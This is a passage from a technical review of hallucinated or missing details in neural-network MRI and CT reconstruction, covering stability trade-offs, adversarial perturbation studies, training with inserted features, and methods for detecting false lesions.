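If τ is 1% of the size of d and L = 1, the output is within 3% of showing the full false detail. With L = 10, it is within 21%. At L = 100 the limit is 201%, so the theorem no longer guarantees a hallucination. So when f is accurate on x + d, greater stability makes the transfer more certain.

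If f reconstructs both x and x + d to within τ, it must be unstable. Its two outputs then differ by at least 98% of the size of d, while the inputs differ by at most 1% of that size, so f amplifies the difference at least 98-fold. Gottschling and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and stability in the version that *SIAM Review* published in 2025.

To show that details can transfer from training images to other images, researchers trained a network on a brain image with two artificial details and gave it 20% of the k-space data. One detail, a cartoon mouse, lay in the null space of the measurements, while the other, a thumb, changed them strongly. The network then added the mouse, but not the thumb, to brain images without it. In a similar CT experiment with 50 viewing angles, a network added the letters "SIAM" to an image that lacked them.

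These experiments show how the transfer works but not how often it happens. The researchers trained each network to reproduce an image with a nearly invisible detail, whereas ordinary training on thousands of scans may not make a network as accurate on any single scan. They also prove that a network with low error on its training set will hallucinate on infinitely many possible sets of images that include the training set. But they show that if the set of images that can occur is known, it is possible to compute a network that makes only small errors on it. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing which images can occur, and it isn't specific to neural networks.

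They prove only that random noise causes hallucinations with a probability above zero, which could be tiny. To make the probability high, they choose noise with a small nonzero average. For AUTOMAP, they took that average from worst-case perturbations of a different image. Their DeepMRI-net example is closer to ordinary scanning because the noise that made the network remove a real feature had an average of zero.

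### How large a false detail can be

Iagaru and colleagues ask how large a hallucination can be for a given scan. They assume that the set of plausible images is bounded and that the noise added to the measurements has length less than ε. The measurement process may be nonlinear. For measurements y, the feasible set contains every plausible image that could have produced y with such noise. Its diameter, D, is the largest distance between any two images in the set.

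If f returns a plausible image that fits y to within the noise, both its output and the true image belong to the feasible set. They are therefore at most D apart, so no false detail can be larger than D. By the earlier argument, any output of f is also at least about D/2 from some image in the set.

Iagaru and colleagues then prove that stability does not protect against hallucination. Suppose f returns only plausible images, and its outputs stay within a distance η of one image z for all permitted changes to y, where η is less than D/2. Some image x in the feasible set is farther than η from z. With suitable noise, the measurements of x equal y, so f returns an image close to z. The difference between z and x is then a false detail. They conclude that jittering does not prevent hallucinations, and the same reasoning applies to training against an adversary.

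In the theorem titled "Transfer of Small Details is Inevitable", "small" means small compared with D. If very different images fit the measurements, a "small" detail can be the size of a lesion. The theorem's conclusion holds for any f that returns a single plausible image consistent with the data, whether or not f is stable, so the theorem does not show that stability causes hallucinations.

The assumption that outputs are plausible may not hold for a robust network, which may return a blurred compromise between x and x + d. This compromise is not a plausible image, so the error no longer counts as a hallucination. Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge that a network can avoid hallucinations by being less accurate. A radiologist may recognise blur and request another scan, but would have no such warning if a lesion had faded into normal tissue.

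Iagaru and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to 12 × 12 pixels and trained the same network to restore them at three noise levels. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test digits. Training with noise of length 0.3 led to some, and noise of length 0.6 led to more and worse ones, including a 4 that became a 9. The closest pairs of reduced images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise this large can hide the difference between two digits. Iagaru and colleagues also left out all the 1s, 3s and 4s during training, which probably made errors on those digits more likely.

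### A perturbation that draws a line

Buğday and colleagues studied false details that do depend on a perturbation. They drew a short white line in the centre of the network's normal reconstruction and used the result as the target for an attack. The attack searches for a perturbation that minimises the sum of two averages:

- the squared difference from the target in the region of the line
- the squared difference from the normal reconstruction everywhere else

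The search takes 150 steps and can change the real part of each k-space value by at most 10⁻⁶. It doesn't need a fully sampled scan. Buğday and colleagues ran it on pretrained U-Nets and end-to-end variational networks, using knee and brain scans from fastMRI.

To see how visible the perturbation was before reconstruction, the researchers compared the original and perturbed versions of the zero-filled images, which come from a plain inverse Fourier transform with zeros for the missing data. They then did the same for the networks' reconstructions. They measured similarity in both cases with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

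| Network | Scans | PSNR, zero-filled | PSNR, reconstructed | SSIM, zero-filled | SSIM, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, single-coil | 55.60 | 34.24 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| U-Net | Knee, multi-coil | 50.35 | 28.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| U-Net | Brain, multi-coil | 61.72 | 26.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Variational network | Knee, multi-coil | 50.69 | 31.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Variational network | Brain, multi-coil | 60.10 | 41.72 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

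The perturbation barely changed the zero-filled images but clearly changed the reconstructions. A short line alone would hardly lower the SSIM to 0.68, so the attack must also have damaged other parts of the image. Buğday and colleagues describe false grooves in brain images and changes in the shape of the knee joint. They identified these features themselves and did not report how often the line appeared.

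The paper treats the attack's final loss, almost always around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success, but whether a loss that small indicates success depends on the scale of the images. A perturbation of about 10⁻⁶ per value changed the zero-filled images by 1 to 2%, which suggests typical pixel values of around 10⁻⁴. The square of such a value is about 10⁻⁸, so by this rough estimate, a loss of that size could still mean large errors.

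To see whether a hospital could detect false detail without the original scan, Buğday and colleagues compared each network's output with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. The PSNR, SSIM and normalised error scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost completely, except for the U-Net's SSIM scores on brain scans, where the overlap was smaller but still too large for reliable detection. The scores probably overlap because the two reconstruction methods already differ on clean scans by more than the false detail changes the image.

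The researchers did not train a network to detect the perturbations, because attackers have repeatedly learned to evade such detectors. That is a good reason to distrust detectors against deliberate attacks, but accidental errors don't adapt to a detector, so one could still be useful in ordinary scanning.

Buğday and colleagues propose adversarial training as a remedy but do not test it. It could plausibly work here, since the false details depend on δ and a network less sensitive to δ should show them more faintly. An adversary that maximises error over the whole image may do little to target a short line, so training with their targeted attack might work better.

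### Training a network to keep small features

Cheng and colleagues reversed the usual design in 2020. Their attacker inserts a small feature into the image, and the network has to reproduce it. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, a follow-up by the same group, uses this procedure:

1. Try small random shapes at random positions in a knee image and keep the one that f reconstructs worst.
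2. Add the shape to the full image, which serves as the target, and add its undersampled version to the network's input.
3. Train f on the altered pair, with ten times as much weight on the error around the shape as on the ordinary image loss.

The researchers trained a U-Net and I-RIM, a recurrent network that had won the single-coil fastMRI challenge, on 973 volumes of single-coil knee scans and used another 199 for validation. In the attack test, each shape had ten connected pixels, and the attacker had 11 tries per image. A shape counted as lost if the normalised squared error around it exceeded 0.25.

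A radiologist drew boxes around real lesions, and the researchers measured the normalised squared error inside the boxes. They also trained a classifier to recognise abnormal patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The table shows each result before and after training with inserted features.

| Network and share of k-space data | Inserted shapes lost | Error in lesion boxes | Abnormal patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
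| U-Net, a quarter | 88.9% → 3.4% | 0.0521 → 0.0528 | 10.26% → 9.77% |
| U-Net, an eighth | 93.0% → 13.4% | 0.0923 → 0.0910 | 14.70% → 14.29% |
| I-RIM, a quarter | 10.6% → 0.01% | 0.0465 → 0.0457 | 5.50% → 5.91% |
| I-RIM, an eighth | 91.0% → 2.9% | 0.0709 → 0.0711 | 7.72% → 8.29% |

The training worked very well for the inserted shapes and lowered the U-Net's overall quality by less than 0.1 dB. For real lesions it made almost no difference. The abstract's 4.8% figure for false negatives matches the relative drop from 10.26% to 9.77%, or about six patches. The difference between the two U-Nets was not statistically significant, and with I-RIM the classifier missed slightly more patches after training. A radiologist who inspected the images saw only slight improvements.

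The classifier is also an imperfect substitute for a radiologist. It missed 13.9% of abnormal patches in fully sampled images. It missed a smaller share in each network's reconstructions from a quarter of the data, partly because it labelled more of the reconstructed patches abnormal, including healthy ones.

The inserted shapes probably don't resemble lesions closely enough. When the researchers instead gave extra weight to the boxes around real lesions, I-RIM's error in those boxes fell from 0.0465 to 0.0423 with a quarter of the data and from 0.0709 to 0.0642 with an eighth. The U-Net's lesion error rose with a quarter of the data and fell with an eighth. Neither network got better at keeping the artificial shapes with this training.

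More than 99% of the inserted shapes left a measurable trace in the undersampled data. The ordinary networks were therefore failing to use information that the scanner had recorded, a fault that training could correct. Training can't help with a detail in the null space, because such a detail leaves no trace in the data.

### How the training target divides the error

Both designs can give f the same input, Ax + Ad, but the target is x in Raj and colleagues' method and x + d in the inserted-feature method. If a share b of the total training weight for this input goes to x + d and the rest to x, the output with the lowest average squared error is

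z = x + bd

The error is then b‖d‖ for the patient without the detail and (1 − b)‖d‖ for the patient with it. Changing b moves error from one patient to the other, but the two errors always add up to ‖d‖. At b = 1/2 both errors are ‖d‖/2, and by the triangle inequality the larger error can't be smaller than this.

Training against measurement perturbations lowers b, so f adds fewer false details but loses more real ones. Training with inserted features raises b and has the opposite effect. Lesions are rare in most training sets, so b is already small. With one lesion for every 99 disturbed healthy scans, b is 0.01 and the lesion almost vanishes from the reconstruction.

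A single f can handle both cases well only if the detail changes the measurements by more than 2ε. Protecting lesions therefore means estimating ‖Ad‖ for the smallest lesion that matters and keeping the budget ε below half that value. If realistic disturbances exceed that limit, the scan needs more or better measurements.

Training with inserted features could make f turn disturbances into false lesions. The U-Net results show no sign of this, because the classifier raised slightly fewer false alarms on healthy patches after training. But the researchers didn't add disturbances that resemble lesions, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

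### Finding false details

If the true image is available, one can subtract it from the reconstruction to see the error. Whole-image scores can miss small details, so Iagaru and colleagues measure error only inside a chosen region. The hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues separate error in the parts of the image that the scanner measured from error in the null space, the parts it could not measure, but they also require the true image.

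Whether an error looks realistic depends on the observer. Granstedt and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible errors and call them impactful if they affect the medical task and benign if they don't. In one of their examples, a network that sharpened a CT image added two loops of bowel and features that looked like plaque. These errors were apparent only when the image was compared with the reference.

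They point out that a worst-case search measures instability but not whether the resulting error is plausible. They recommend testing how well people or algorithms can use the images for a task such as detecting a lesion. They also discuss the hallucination index, which compares the distributions of true and reconstructed images, but note that choosing a cut-off between faithful and hallucinated results is hard.

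In clinical use there is no true image to compare with. Iagaru and colleagues propose a manual check for linear measurement models:

1. Apply A to the reconstruction and check that the result fits y to within the noise.
2. Choose a detail from another scan and paste it into the reconstruction. To question a detail that is already there, paste normal tissue over it instead.
3. Keep only the null-space part of this change. In single-coil MRI, this means setting its recorded frequencies to zero.
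4. Blend the edges and check whether the altered image still looks realistic.

If it does, the scan data can't show which version is correct. If step 3 badly distorts the detail, the detail would have left a trace in the measurements, so that part of the reconstruction is more trustworthy.

They tried this on a U-Net that reconstructed brain scans from an eighth of the data. Pasted blood vessels and a pineal cyst still looked realistic after step 3. The U-Net's output was nearly the same with and without each detail, and showed none of them. If the image with the cyst had been the true one, the U-Net would have missed the cyst. A mass changed noticeably in step 3, so the measurements contained information about it.

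The researchers also replaced a brain ventricle, a fluid-filled space, in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their quality checks. For each pair, the larger of the network's two errors was usually above the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. The minimum is therefore a useful estimate of how serious such errors can be.

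The manual check works only if someone suspects the right detail. Iagaru and colleagues also tried to automate the search by looking for two scans in the data set that fit the same measurements. Among more than 16,500 brain slices, the measurements of even the closest pairs differed by more than noise could cause, so the search was unusable for MRI.

In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) generate alternative images instead. They start from a finished reconstruction and change selected regions so that a lesion-detection network responds to them as differently as possible. After each change they restore the recorded k-space values, so every version still fits the data. The whole process takes about three seconds per image.

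A separate detector found more of the annotated lesions in sets of three such images than in three ordinary reconstructions. Its average precision stayed similar or improved, so the extra findings were not simply false alarms. The method worked only when an adversarially trained detection network guided the changes. Adversarial training can therefore help uncover missed lesions even when the reconstruction network is not trained this way. But Morshuis and colleagues used the separate detector in place of doctors and did not test robustly trained reconstruction networks.

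### What a direct test would need

Each of these studies covers part of the question. The inserted-feature study compared training methods on real lesions, but relied mainly on a classifier and did not train against measurement perturbations. Iagaru and colleagues added and removed details, but their MRI tests used a single U-Net with ordinary training. Buğday and colleagues triggered false details but did not train a network to resist them.

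A direct test would combine three elements:

- **Lesions inserted into healthy scans and removed from diseased ones.** This makes it possible to count both false and missing lesions. The set should include lesions in the null space, lesions that change the measurements by about ε, and lesions that change them by much more than 2ε.
- **The same network design trained in several ways.** The versions should include ordinary training, jittering, gradient search, a perturbation generator G and inserted features. Each needs testing with and without perturbations.
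- **Expert readers.** Several radiologists should mark the lesions they see without knowing which network produced the image.

The theory predicts that no training method will enable a network to tell whether a null-space lesion is present. For lesions near ε, training against perturbations should reduce false lesions but increase missed ones, and training with inserted features should do the reverse. For lesions well above 2ε, a good network should be able to keep the lesion and resist the perturbation.

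The test also needs enough lesions. Detecting a drop in the share of missed lesions from 10% to 5% takes about 430 lesions per network, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions with 80% power and a 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 10.26% to 9.77%, as in the inserted-feature study, would take about 59,000 per network. Showing readers the same lesions in every network's images would reduce these numbers, but several patches from one patient cannot count as independent cases.
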